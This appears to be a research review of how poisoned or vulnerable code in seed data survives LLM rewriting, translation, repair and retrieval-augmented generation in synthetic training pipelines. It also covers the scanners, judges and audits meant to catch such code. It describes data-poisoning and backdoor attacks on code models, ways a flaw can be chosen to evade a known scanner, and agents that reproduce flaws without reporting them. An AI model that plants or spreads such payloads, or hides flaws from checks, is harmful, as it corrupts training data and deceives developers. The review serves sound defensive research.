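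Wu and colleagues then added a short passage to the agent's standing instructions. In it they described the features of the planted pattern, called them possible signs of tampering, and told the agent not to copy them unless the task needed them. This cut the rate to at most 1.8 percent for every model on the main tasks. The highest rate in any test was 6.7 percent, or one task of 15. No model completed significantly fewer tasks as a result.

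The instruction worked because it was specific. Two vaguer warnings, which told the agent to be careful but did not mention the pattern, lowered DeepSeek's rate only from 41.8 percent to 30.1 and 31.4 percent. Halloran and Bhatt's safety prompt, which described malicious intent in general terms, was likewise little more effective against backdoors than plain paraphrasing. The specific instruction also discouraged harmless copying, lowering DeepSeek's control rate from 13.7 to 2.0 percent.

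The instruction did hold up against reworded versions of the pattern, with no rate above 1.3 percent. But a developer could write it only if they knew what the poison looked like, and Wu and colleagues did not report testing it against the plain payload. A weak cipher mode such as ECB has no comment or wrapper to describe, and a developer could name the mode in the instruction only if they already suspected it.

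### From writing tools to writing training data

The agents had to write a tool that others could reuse, and code that looks like shared infrastructure belongs in such a tool. A rewriter inventing a self-contained programming exercise has less reason to keep that code. Wu and colleagues have some evidence that the fit between code and task matters. When they made the theft look like a necessary part of the task, only 6.5 percent of tasks produced a copy, even without the protective instruction.

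The prompts also differ in how much code they contain. The planted tool that Wu and colleagues print is several dozen lines long, with the payload and the three parts of the pattern spread over most of them. OSS-Instruct gives the rewriter at most 15 lines of a file, so the rewriter would usually get a fragment that does nothing. It might also get the comment or the payload but not both.

Copying could be more likely in data generation than in the agent experiments. An agent had five tools to imitate and a bug report that determined what it had to write. In OSS-Instruct, the snippet is the only example in the prompt and the new task is based on it. The snippet is therefore always relevant, and relevance raised DeepSeek's copy rate. In-place rewriting ties the output even more closely to the original, because the rewriter receives the whole file and has to preserve what it does.

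The nearest available figure for a plain malicious payload in a seed is 14 percent per exposure, but it is probably a poor guide for any particular pipeline. It does not apply to Evol-Instruct when the payload is in the seed's answer.

### Code generated from flawed examples

In retrieval-augmented code generation, a system searches a code collection for examples that resemble a request and adds them to the prompt. Studies of poisoned collections mostly use vulnerable payloads. The models in these studies copied those payloads far more often than DeepSeek copied the plain malicious payload.

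Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, started with 12,053 functions from real projects, each in a flawed and a repaired version. They used the comment describing each function as the request for it, and a language model wrote the request if there was no comment. They filled the knowledge base with the repaired versions, then added the flawed function that best matched each request. With one example in the prompt, the share of flawed answers rose from 29 to 48 percent for CodeLlama and from 26 to 42 percent for GPT-4o.

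Those are averages over all requests, but only 38 percent of the prompts contained a flawed example. If the planted code affected only the answers to those prompts, the rise among them was 19 / 38, or 50 points, for CodeLlama and 16 / 38, or 42 points, for GPT-4o. The models could mostly copy code from the prompt, because the collection contained the repaired version of the function each request described, and often a nearly identical flawed function.

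The measurements are also quite noisy. A language model judged whether each answer was flawed, and hand checks found it right 72 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the programming language. With a weaker, keyword-based search program and nine planted functions per request, only 7 percent of prompts contained a flawed example, yet CodeLlama's rate of flawed answers rose by 10 points, of which at most 7 or 8 can have come from the planted code.

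Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, planted 85 flawed functions among 12,053 sound ones. They wrote each function to suit one expected request, gave it one chosen flaw, and added a comment claiming the code was safe. Each planted function was among the three examples in the prompt for its request. The flaw then appeared in 80 percent of the answers from Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and 93 percent of those from Code Llama.

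The false comments made little difference, as Code Llama reproduced the flaw in 79 of 85 cases with them and 77 without them. When Gadey and colleagues replaced the planted functions with sound versions, Code Llama produced the same type of flaw in 25 cases, so roughly 52 of the 77 are due to the flawed code. Some flaws were copied less often than others. All three models reproduced unsafe handling of stored data objects in only 5 of 10 cases, but reproduced a flaw that lets users run their own code in all 10.

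Gadey and colleagues also tried 50 requests they had not anticipated. A planted function reached the prompt in eight cases, and the model reproduced a flaw in six of them. Eight cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that copying doesn't require a perfect match. The figures here also depend on which model judges the answers. The main judge found the flaw in 80 percent of the Qwen answers, and a second judge found it in all of them.

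The rate was 80 to 93 percent for these flaws and perhaps 14 percent for a plain malicious payload. One would expect such a gap if models copy the code a task needs, since the task needs the flawed lines but not the code for the theft. The size of the gap is uncertain, though, because the models in the two experiments differ greatly in size, and the flawed examples matched their requests more closely than the planted tools matched bug reports.

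*SoK* (2025), a review of security in AI coding that includes its own experiments, reports no such copying. It gave six models 200 flawed functions and, as a control, the repaired versions of the same functions. Flaws were only 1.0 to 5.5 percent more common after the flawed versions, a difference that was not statistically significant. About 45 percent of answers were flawed in either case. An experiment with 200 functions can detect a difference of about 10 points, so this one rules out effects as large as Lin and colleagues' but not small ones. The statistical test also did not account for both groups using the same functions. On average, each model reproduced 48 flaws only after the flawed version and 31 only after the repaired one, which looks like a modest effect.

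How the example relates to the task may explain why these results differ. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, kept each task fixed and changed only the security of the code around it. In one experiment, agents built a new web application in a folder that already contained other, independent applications. Compared with an empty folder, the share of new applications that were both correct and secure fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the existing applications had security flaws, and rose by 4.4 points when they were secure.

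In the other experiment, agents filled in a missing piece of a real C or C++ project that contained similar code elsewhere. The share of secure results was 25 to 49 percentage points lower when the similar code was flawed than when it was sound, and the gap averaged 35.4 points across five models. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91 to 42 percent. The experiment had no version without similar code, so the gap combines the harm from flawed examples with the help from sound ones. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) gives an example of such help. GPT-5.4 left out a safety check in every run with four kinds of context, but included it in every run once the prompt contained a sibling function that had the check.

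These agents used recent, strong models, so copying is not limited to small models. However, flaws in neighbouring applications had little consistent effect when they were of a type that could not occur in the new application. A seed that encrypts in ECB mode should therefore pass on its flaw mainly when the derived task also involves encryption.

The agents' instructions affected the gap, and a rewriter's prompt might have a similar effect. Telling agents to follow the project's existing style widened the gap in the C and C++ projects to 39–55 points. Warning them about bugs in existing code, or reminding them of good security practice, narrowed it to 11–32 points. In the web applications, the warning also reduced the benefit of sound examples, so it seems to have made agents copy less overall rather than copy more carefully.

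When asked afterwards whether their code contained any bugs, three of the agents identified the copied flaw in 64 to 76 percent of cases, though they had rarely mentioned it when they submitted the work. A separate review of each derived example might therefore catch many of the flaws that a strong rewriter copies. However, these percentages are for memory errors in C and C++, and a weak cipher mode in a working function may be harder to recognise as a mistake.

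## Vulnerable code under LLM rewriting, translation and repair

In the copying experiments, a model wrote new code with a flawed example in its prompt. In-place rewriting differs because the model has to change the flawed code itself, and the flaw may count as part of the behaviour it has to preserve.

The best evidence comes from studies of software maintenance, which did not involve poisoning. Researchers gave a model code whose flaws they knew, asked it to translate, improve or repair the code, and counted the flaws afterwards. Let k be the share of flawed files that are still flawed after rewriting, and a the share of sound files that become flawed. Some of the files counted in k would probably have come out flawed even if they had started sound, so k − a better measures the original flaw's effect.

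### Translation into another programming language

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Code Crosses Borders*, collected 720 files in Java, PHP, C and C++, most of them from real projects with publicly recorded vulnerabilities. Of these files, 240 still contained the flaw and 480 were patched versions. Five language models translated the Java and PHP files into both Python and Go, and the C and C++ files into Rust, producing 6,000 translations. Two security researchers judged each translation independently, and a third settled disagreements. The table gives percentages averaged over the five models.

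| Translation | Flawed files still flawed (k) | Patched files that became flawed (a) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java to Python | 69.3 | 42.6 | 26.7 |
| Java to Go | 65.7 | 38.5 | 27.2 |
| PHP to Python | 75.7 | 41.5 | 34.2 |
| PHP to Go | 72.7 | 37.6 | 35.1 |
| C or C++ to Rust | 54.5 | 18.2 | 36.3 |
| All | 65.4 | 36.9 | 28.5 |

The last row understates the difference, because C and C++ files make up a third of the translations from flawed code but only a seventh of those from patched code. With the same mix in both groups, a would be about 33 percent and the difference about 33 points. So roughly half of k comes from the flaw in the source, and the other half is flaws these models would probably have added anyway. Only 63 percent of the translations worked like the originals, so the rates also include broken programs that a pipeline with tests would discard.

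Rust has the lowest k and the largest difference. Its compiler rejects many memory errors, so the models seldom added any, and they added none when they used only the part of the language that the compiler checks. More than half of the flawed C and C++ files were still flawed after translation to Rust.

The rates also varied by type of flaw. Missing or inadequate input checks survived in 81 percent of cases, and the models introduced them into 32 percent of the patched files. Translating line by line doesn't add a check that the original lacks. Cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser, survived in 61 percent of cases, and the models introduced it into 49 percent of the patched files, so the state of the original file made little difference. Web frameworks protect against this flaw in different ways, so a model that moves code between them can accidentally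 remove or add protection.

Translation can also reduce the share of flawed programs in a collection. In *SoK*, six models translated 199 working programs that people had written for five security-related tasks, some with AI help. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, judged 80.3 percent of the originals and 65.0 percent of the translations to be flawed. By human labels, 76.2 percent of the originals were flawed. The dataset description lists 143 secure and 56 insecure programs, which doesn't fit either figure for the originals, so the "secure" and "insecure" labels are probably swapped.

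The two studies agree better than their conclusions suggest. If a share p of a collection is flawed, the share after translation is

p × k + (1 − p) × a

With the average rates of Chang and colleagues and p at 80.3 percent, this gives about 60 percent, not far from the 65.0 percent that *SoK* measured. The same rates would leave the share of flawed programs unchanged if it started at about 52 percent, and would raise it if it started lower. Translation therefore improved the programs in *SoK* largely because so many of them were already flawed. In a training set of 1,000 files like those of Chang and colleagues, 10 of them poisoned, translation would leave six or seven of the ten flawed and add flaws to about 365 others. Those files were chosen because a security flaw was possible in them, though, and most training examples offer fewer opportunities for one.

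The improvement in *SoK* was also uneven across tasks. It was largest in a digital-signature task, where the models consistently replaced insecure random-number generators in Python with secure ones. The task closest to the ECB seed, which asked for functions to encrypt and decrypt text with a secret key, showed little change.

### Repeated rounds of improvement

A pipeline may also ask a model to improve code repeatedly in the same language. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten short C and Java programs that they had checked for flaws with several tools and by hand. GPT-4o revised each program ten times under each of four kinds of instruction, producing 400 outputs. The researchers counted 387 distinct flaws, all of which the model must have added because the starting code was sound.

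*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of 24 Python and Java programs, each revised for ten rounds under each of four kinds of instruction, for a total of 96 chains of revisions. Semgrep, a program that scans code for known patterns of flaws, found more flaws at the end than at the start in 43.7 percent of GPT-4o's chains. The table compares the two studies.

| Instruction | Flaws added, Shukla and colleagues | Of these, critical | Chains that got worse, Chen and colleagues (%) | Average lines changed, Chen and colleagues |
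|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 | 52.8 | 79.6 |
| Make it better, with no further detail | 67 | 14 | 44.5 | 60.5 |
| Make it more efficient | 124 | 37 | 38.2 | 40.6 |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 | 28.6 | 36.4 |

In both studies, code got worse most often when the model was asked to add features and least often when it was asked to improve security, though even the security instruction made some code worse. The percentages from Chen and colleagues are a little unreliable, because they don't correspond to whole numbers of chains if each instruction had 24, and they average 41 percent rather than 43.7. The headline figure from Shukla and colleagues, a 37.6 percent rise in critical flaws after five rounds, is also hard to interpret, because the starting code had no flaws to measure a rise from.

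One can still estimate from their data how long an added flaw lasts. The average output had 2.1 flaws in the first two rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 after that. This adds up to about 46 per chain, counting a flaw again in each round where it appears. The average chain had about ten distinct flaws, so if Shukla and colleagues counted each of those once, a flaw stayed in the code for nearly five rounds on average. That is probably an underestimate, since flaws still there at the end might have lasted longer. So once a flaw is in the code, a model that isn't looking for it tends to keep it.

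Newer models did less damage when Chen and colleagues repeated the test. They counted only critical and high-severity flaws this time, and 10.5 percent of the chains got worse with GPT-5 Nano, 6.2 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 percent with DeepSeek V3. These rates are not comparable with GPT-4o's 43.7 percent, which includes minor flaws. But the average number of serious flaws per program barely changed with any of the three models, and it fell slightly with DeepSeek.

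Llama 3.3, an older model, rewrote SwallowCode. In *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025), it introduced 135 confirmed vulnerabilities while fixing bugs in real Python projects from SWE-bench. The developers who originally fixed the same bugs introduced 12. On a smaller set of bugs, GPT-5.4 nano introduced three vulnerabilities and the developers two. Llama 3.3 probably added some flaws to the SwallowCode files too, although tidying a file is a different task from fixing a bug.

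Scanning the code after each round doesn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked for simpler code and the model deleted the function that checked user input. Semgrep and a second scanner, CodeQL, reported nothing, because the remaining code matched none of their patterns. When Chen and colleagues rejected every GPT-5 Nano revision that triggered a new Semgrep warning, no chain got worse by Semgrep's count. According to a separate review by Claude Opus 4.5, however, 20.8 percent of chains (20 of 96) had lost some protection, compared with 12.5 percent (12 of 96) without the scan. The researchers conclude that scanning may even encourage riskier changes, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

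### Bugs that a model writes from memory

A rewriter might also restore a flaw that is not in its prompt. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied 546 bugs that developers had made and later fixed in open-source Java projects. They gave seven models the code before each faulty line and asked them to continue it. On average, a model's next line was closer to the corrected version in 151 cases and closer to the faulty one in 149. Of the lines they classed as buggy, 44 percent were identical to the original bug, rising to 83 percent for GPT-4o.

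The models may have memorised the faulty versions, which are public. Some of the mistakes may also be natural guesses, such as using the first of two similar variables where the code needs the second. Guo and colleagues studied ordinary bugs, but if the same happens with security flaws, a rewriter could remove a common weakness from a seed and then reproduce it from memory. An attacker's unusual payload would not return this way, because it would not be in the rewriter's training data.

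### Telling the model to find and fix the flaw

In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), five code models wrote programs, criticised their own work and revised it over three rounds. An automatic detector found flaws in a quarter to a third of the first versions, and weak cryptography was among the most common. Revision reduced the number of flaws for all five models.

This seems to contradict the results for GPT-4o, which added 38 flaws when Shukla and colleagues asked it to improve security. The starting code probably explains the difference, because a model reviewing flawed code has something obvious to fix, while one reviewing sound code for the eighth time changes things that were fine. Shukla and colleagues found that 27 percent of the security rounds made the code safer, mostly within the first three rounds. But about eight of the 38 flaws were cryptography mistakes,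 in which the model had replaced standard library calls with its own code or chosen outdated ciphers. An instruction to improve security could therefore introduce a weak cipher into seed code whose encryption was sound, especially over many rounds.

In *Secure-Instruct*, Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) used the repair step to make training data. They took descriptions of 44 types of flaw from the public CWE catalogue and matched them with programming languages, making 78 pairs. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote ten deliberately vulnerable snippets per pair, or 1,560 in total. Two scanners, CodeQL and SonarQube, both found the intended flaw in only 475 of them. The models then wrote five repairs for each of these 475 snippets, and the scanners checked the repairs.

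After these checks and the removal of examples that resembled the test questions, 856 pairs of flawed and repaired code remained, covering only 25 of the 44 types of flaw. If every snippet had five repair attempts, those pairs are 36 percent of about 2,375 attempts. The models' true success rate must be somewhat higher, because removing duplicates also discarded some good repairs. But the conditions were favourable, since the prompt described the flaw, the snippet was about 50 lines long, and repair was the model's only task.

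The number of confirmed snippets may be low because the models failed to write the flaw the prompt asked for, or because the scanners missed it. A scanner that misses a flaw will also pass a repair that leaves it in place. When Chang and colleagues tested CodeQL on 60 translated Python files, it found only 29 percent of the flawed ones. Li and colleagues hand-checked 291 snippets that CodeQL had passed and found all of them secure, but those snippets were answers to benchmark tasks, some of which came from CodeQL's own examples, so this was an easier test.

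Li and colleagues also had the models write secure code directly, without a flawed version first. They fine-tuned four models on similar amounts of this data and of the data that began with flawed code. How often the fine-tuned models wrote secure code differed by at most three points between the two kinds of data. A developer who finds a flawed seed may therefore lose little by discarding it and asking for a secure example on the same subject.

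Code may still be vulnerable after an LLM appears to have repaired it. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) describes a synthetic dataset of secure code that a model refined in several rounds. In one example, a function still passed an unchecked file name to the operating system's command line after the first round. Two more rounds removed the flaw but added so many layers of protection that the code looked unnatural, which could make it worse training data.

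Chang and colleagues tested two prompts for code translation. One told the model to avoid common vulnerabilities, and the other added human-written reports on up to three similar pieces of code that had gone wrong in translation. The general warning removed 25 percent of the flaws in GPT-4o mini's translations and 11 percent of those in DeepSeek V3's, while the prompt with specific reports removed 33 percent for both. In Halloran and Bhatt's experiments with ordinary text, retrieved examples also worked better than a safety prompt alone.

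The test covered only 67 files, all of which must have been flawed under the original prompt, and the figures for GPT-4o mini correspond to 17 and 22 repaired files. When researchers select files that a model got wrong, almost any change to the prompt will fix some of them. Chang and colleagues did not test a prompt with an irrelevant change, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the warnings.

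### Removing triggers from code

Some methods clean code by removing only the trigger. *CodePurify* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this for code models that may already have a backdoor. It hides each variable name and each statement in turn, and records how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes. In poisoned code, one element should account for nearly all of the change, because the model relies on the trigger, while in clean code the change is spread across many elements.

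CodePurify measures this with entropy, which is low when the changes are concentrated in one place. If Iᵢ is the change from hiding element i, the method converts the changes into shares and calculates the entropy H:

Pᵢ = exp(Iᵢ) / Σ exp(Iⱼ), H = −Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ

If H is below a threshold, the method treats the code as poisoned, and a second model, CodeBERT, replaces the element with the largest change with something that fits the surrounding code. Mu and colleagues suggest a default threshold of 0.1, but the formula as printed can't produce a value that low for code with more than one element. Every change lies between 0 and 1, so even for just two elements with changes of 1 and 0, the shares are 73 and 27 percent and H is 0.58. The implementation presumably rescales the changes first.

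Mu and colleagues tested the method on two models, three tasks, four attacks and two levels of poisoning. Compared with the best rival defence, it lowered the average attack success rate by 40 percent for detecting faulty code, 40 percent for detecting duplicated code and 12 percent for repairing programs.

The method would do little for a synthetic-data pipeline. It needs a model that has already learned the trigger, because a clean rewriter doesn't react unusually to it. A developer would first have to train a model on the suspect data and then use that model to search the data. The method also looks for a single name or statement to replace. Hossen and colleagues' trigger was the subject of the request, and the newer attack by Tran and colleagues used the formatting of a whole file, so neither has a single element to replace. Finally, the method leaves the payload in place, so replacing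 a variable name in the ECB seed would not remove the vulnerability.

### What decides whether a flaw survives

The prompt can push an LLM toward removing a flaw or keeping it. The CodeBreaker attack (2024) told an LLM to rewrite vulnerable code while keeping the flaw. *LLM-based Vulnerable Code Augmentation* (2025) uses similar instructions for a legitimate purpose, telling a model to vary flawed functions without fixing them to produce training data for flaw detectors. Most pipelines give neither instruction, because their prompts don't mention security.

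A general reminder about security helps less when the surrounding code is flawed. In the C and C++ experiment by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, given such a reminder, wrote secure code every time when similar code in the project was sound, but only 68 percent of the time when it was flawed. When agents without a reminder reproduced a flaw, their explanations mentioned following similar code elsewhere in 76.5 percent of cases. These explanations may not reflect what happened inside the model, but they are consistent with the results.

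How easy the flaw is to recognise also matters. The models in *SoK* reliably replaced insecure random-number generators, perhaps because the choice of library shows the problem. Missing input checks, which leave no such sign, survived translation most often. The name of a cipher mode is visible in the code, so a model could in principle recognise ECB as easily as a bad random-number generator. People do not reliably spot flaws in translated code. Chang and colleagues asked 30 developers to judge eight translations and found an average accuracy of 49.6 percent, with the most experienced group reaching 67.2 percent.

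An LLM that changes less of the original code keeps more of its flaws but adds fewer new ones. Qwen2.5-Coder, a model specialised in programming, translated slightly more accurately than GPT-4o mini and added fewer flaws, but it also kept more of the existing ones (71.9 against 68.6 percent). In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the four instructions rank in the same order by lines changed as by the share of chains that got worse. Within each instruction, however, the amount of change correlated only weakly with the number of new flaws, so the kind of change probably matters more than its size.

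In the encryption task of *SoK*, the flaw rate barely changed even though the models had to rewrite every line in a different language. Restyling a Python file in Python changes much less, so an ECB seed would probably survive restyling more often than translation.

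## What published pipelines and datasets show

Developers of code datasets usually check the examples before or after the rewriting step, mostly to remove code that is broken, repetitive or of little use for training. So when these checks remove a poisoned example, it is usually by accident.

### The checks around the rewriting step

OpenCodeInstruct, a public set of 5 million Python tasks with answers, combines several of these checks. To build it, Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues (2025) had a model read Python functions from public repositories and write 1.43 million tasks inspired by them, as in OSS-Instruct. They kept the tasks, discarded the model's solutions, and added 25,443 programming problems, mostly from competition sites. They then used one round of evolution steps and Self-Instruct-style generation to turn these seeds into almost 9 million new tasks.

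They then dropped every task that contained Python code, because such tasks were noisy and came mainly from an evolution method that asks for code repair. They also removed tasks that overlapped with benchmarks, which left about 5 million, and another model wrote new answers to these. Dropping the tasks with code was meant to improve quality, but it also blocks the main way flawed code can pass through an evolution step. Because the old solutions were discarded too, an ECB seed can influence an answer only through the wording of the task, for example if the task asks for ECB by name.

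The table gives a rough judgement of what each common check could catch when a payload does reach the derived example.

| Check | Where it appears | Malicious payload | Vulnerable payload such as ECB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling the code | Fujii and colleagues | No | No |
| Scoring style with a linter | Fujii and colleagues | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Removing near-duplicates | Ahmad and colleagues | Only some repeated copies | Only some repeated copies |
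| Running tests | Ahmad and colleagues | Only if the payload disrupts the program | No |
| Scoring by an LLM judge | Ahmad and colleagues | Yes, if the judge looks for unrelated code | Rarely, unless the judge looks for flaws |
| Security scanning | Li and colleagues | Rarely | Often, if the scanner has a rule for the flaw |

Tests check whether code works, and code with a payload can still work, as ECB encryption does. A test that expects the same output for the same input would accept ECB and reject sound encryption, whose output should differ each time. Ahmad and colleagues had a model write ten tests per answer with the answer in the prompt, so the tests may only describe what the code already does.

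Running the tests would also run a credential-stealing payload. A developer who recorded network traffic during the tests might notice it, but the pass/fail results would not reveal it unless the theft crashed the program.

Ahmad and colleagues kept answers that failed tests and published the test results with the examples, so users can decide whether to filter them out. Users have little reason to filter strictly, because a model fine-tuned on 500,000 examples that passed every test solved 83.1 percent of HumanEval, compared with 82.9 percent for a model trained on 500,000 random examples.

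Selecting the examples that an LLM judge had given full marks worked better, at 84.8 percent. The judge scored each answer on whether it met the requirements, whether its logic was correct and whether it handled unusual inputs. The third criterion might lower the score of a function that never checks its input, but none of the three covers the choice of cipher mode. The judge could also miss a malicious payload, since the top mark for requirements goes to code that "fully meets or exceeds" them, and extra code need not count against an answer. The judge's instructions matter a great deal, because a similar check nearly eliminated the attack tested by Hossen and colleagues when they asked GPT-3.5 specifically to look for code that didn't match the request. In OpenCodeInstruct the judge was also the model that had written the answers and the tests, and Ahmad and colleagues note that it tended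 to rate the answers highly.

The near-duplicate filter compares the wording of tasks. An evolution step that adds only ten words leaves most of a task unchanged, so the filter may drop some of the copies descended from one poisoned seed. But it would keep the same flawed answer if it appeared under several differently worded tasks.

SwallowCode also has no stage that inspects the rewritten code. Both of its filters run before the rewriter, so any flaw the rewriter keeps or adds goes into the dataset. Fujii and colleagues tested another filter, in which Llama 3.3 scored files from 0 to 10 on criteria from a Python style guide and files scoring below 6 were discarded. They left it out because it improved benchmark results by less than a point. That filter would also have run before rewriting, and none of its criteria covered security.

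*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes CraneCode, a replica of SwallowCode made with the same filters and rewriting prompts. The developers replaced the Llama rewriter with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to avoid the licence terms attached to Llama's output. They chose to replicate SwallowCode because it had raised coding scores more than any other synthetic code data they considered.

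Security scanning is commonly recommended. The survey *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), for example, recommends filtering out insecure practices with linters and static analysers, which examine code without running it. Neither OpenCodeInstruct nor SwallowCode lists a security scan among its steps. Li and colleagues did scan, and they kept 15,600 examples of the secure code their models wrote directly, after neither CodeQL nor SonarQube found a flaw in them. For some of their training, they mixed security examples with an existing Evol-Instruct dataset to preserve the models' general programming ability, but that dataset came from outside their scanning pipeline.

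Scanners mostly look for careless code. A payload that reads a password file and sends it to a server uses ordinary file and network functions, so a scanner has few ways to detect that the programmer meant harm. Some scanners flag web requests that lack a time limit, so they could flag the payload for that reason instead of for the theft.

### Security audits of the data

No one appears to have published a security audit of Code Alpaca, the Evol-Instruct code sets, the OSS-Instruct data or their successors, or of rewritten corpora such as SwallowCode and CraneCode. Published audits mostly cover human-written code of the kind used as seeds.

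*Taught by the Flawed* (Xia and Alalfi, 2025) ran Bandit, a security scanner for Python, on part of CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions from public repositories. *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) ran Semgrep on 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, a large collection of public source code, using 686 rules, 582 of them about security. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) used version histories instead of a scanner. It looked up each file from the smaller, deduplicated release of The Stack's second version, from which both SwallowCode and CraneCode take their Python files, in an archive covering nearly all public projects. It counted a file as vulnerable if the commit message for a later change to it named a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

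| Audit | Sample | Method | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Alalfi | 113,811 Python functions | Bandit | 6.1% |
| Improta and colleagues | 4,413,130 Python functions | Semgrep | 5.0% for any quality problem, about 1% for security |
| Jahanshahi and Mockus | 87.2 million files in 17 languages | Later fixes that name a CVE | 0.02% (19,944 files) |

The highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of more than 250, and much of the difference comes from the methods. Bandit counts missing time limits as well as serious flaws, and Xia and Alalfi say their figure includes false alarms they couldn't check by hand. The count based on version histories is probably far too low, because only about 10 percent of the files had a newer version and many fixes don't mention a CVE. The count may also include some files without flaws, since one change can fix a flaw in one file and adjust several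 others.

Pylint can flag code at even higher rates. Improta and colleagues cite earlier work in which it flagged 39 to 97 percent of the functions in three datasets, mostly for bad indentation and long lines.

These rates make it hard to find a poisoned minority. Hossen and colleagues needed to poison only 1 percent of their data. Even if Semgrep found every planted flaw, adding that much vulnerable code to a set like the one it scanned would raise the security figure only from about 1 percent to 2 percent. A different choice of rules could also cause a change that small. An attacker's flaw may not look unusual either, since weak cryptography was already among the five most common security problems in the sample.

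SecureCode is a public set of examples that teach programmers and models to avoid vulnerabilities. *We Fact-Checked Our Own Security Dataset. Here's What We Fixed*, an audit by the dataset's makers, reports that many of its references to real security incidents did not hold up, and that a handful of the "secure" examples still contained the flaw they were supposed to fix. "A handful" is too vague to calculate a rate. The makers removed those examples, which are especially bad training data because they present flawed code as the correct answer.

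*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) gives indirect evidence. Models fine-tuned on 33,000 Evol-Instruct examples wrote less secure code than models also trained on 465 examples of security fixes. This doesn't show that the Evol-Instruct answers were flawed, because the security examples could improve a model even if the rest of its training code were sound.

### What removing the flagged code achieves

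To test whether their scan was useful for training, Improta and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, one on all 4.4 million functions and one without those that Semgrep had flagged or found to be syntactically wrong. Each model then wrote its own version of the same 551,641 functions. Semgrep flagged 5.85 percent of the first model's functions and 2.16 percent of the second's. The two models solved about the same share of HumanEval problems (51 and 50 percent).

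Most of the improvement was in code quality rather than security. The total number of problems fell by 69 percent, from 73,251 to 22,466, while security problems fell by 45 percent, from about 5,030 (6.87 percent of the total) to about 2,760 (12.29 percent). DeepSeek-Coder had produced about 5,150 security problems before any fine-tuning, so many of them probably came from its earlier training. A developer can't expect to remove those by scanning only the fine-tuning data.

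The experiment used Semgrep both to clean the data and to evaluate the results, so a flaw it doesn't detect would have stayed in the training set without appearing in the final count. An attacker who knew which scanner a developer used could choose such a flaw to avoid detection.

Xia and Alalfi ran a similar comparison but learned little from it. They gave two models five prompts each, and most of the answers were not working code. For the prompt about encrypting a string, neither model wrote any encryption.

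### Comparing seeds with derived examples

No published audit appears to follow a flaw from a seed to the examples derived from it. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025), a benchmark of whether models write secure code, gives some evidence on how derived examples differ from their seeds. To make the tests harder, its developers had GPT-4o evolve unfinished programs in which a careless completion would create a vulnerability. They used four methods based on WizardCoder's, leaving out the one that adds erroneous code. The prompts asked for more complexity and not for security, yet 40 percent of the evolved programs already contained protections such as input validation or checks for null pointers. The paper attributes this to GPT-4o's high security standards.

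So a strong rewriter can make a seed safer without being asked. But 40 percent isn't the share of flaws removed, because the seeds were incomplete programs and the flaw would normally have appeared only when another model finished them. The developers kept 270 new scenarios and discarded the protected versions, which were no use for their test but which a developer of training data would have kept.

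SwallowCode and CraneCode would allow a better comparison with little effort. Both datasets start from the same Python collection and use the same filters and prompts, but different rewriters. An auditor could scan the filtered originals and both rewritten versions with the same tool. This would show whether rewriting raises or lowers the flaw rate, and how much the choice of rewriter matters. To learn which flaws survived, the auditor would also need to match each rewritten file to its original.

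Without that match, a flagged example doesn't show whether the rewriter copied the flaw from the seed or added it to a sound one. The kind of flaw is sometimes a clue. In the code that DeepSeek-Coder wrote for Improta and colleagues, a common problem was an "if" statement whose two branches did the same thing, which is rare in code written by people. Weak cryptography isn't a clue because both people and models produce it.

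### What scanners miss

Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, gave seven AI tools 81 prompts that invite 12 types of flaw, then searched the results with CodeQL. CodeQL found no instances of six of the types, including SQL injection, so an audit that relied on it alone would have reported a rate of zero for each of them. For three of the six, CodeQL had no suitable query. Morkonda and colleagues judged the queries insufficient and had GPT-4o look for those six types instead.

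A scanner's mistakes can also distort the measured rate of flawed code. Suppose 100 of a dataset's 10,000 examples are flawed. Chang and colleagues found that CodeQL detected 29 percent of the flawed files among their Python translations, so at that rate it would catch 29 of the 100. If it also flagged 2 percent of the sound examples, an assumed rate, it would add 198 false alarms. The measured flaw rate would be 2.3 percent instead of the true 1 percent, and only about one in eight flagged examples would actually be flawed. Deleting every flagged example would leave 71 flawed ones in the data.

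### Recorded poisoning

There appears to be no record of anyone deliberately poisoning a public code instruction set or a rewritten code corpus. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on the quality of training data and generated code, ten of which link vulnerable training examples to insecure output. The deliberate poisoning it describes among those ten is a controlled experiment in which researchers planted triggered malicious examples in training data for hardware-design code, and the trained model reproduced the payload. Outside the lab, a ChatGPT script sent a user's wallet key to a fraudulent site, but nobody has shown that an attacker deliberately planted the site's address in a training set.

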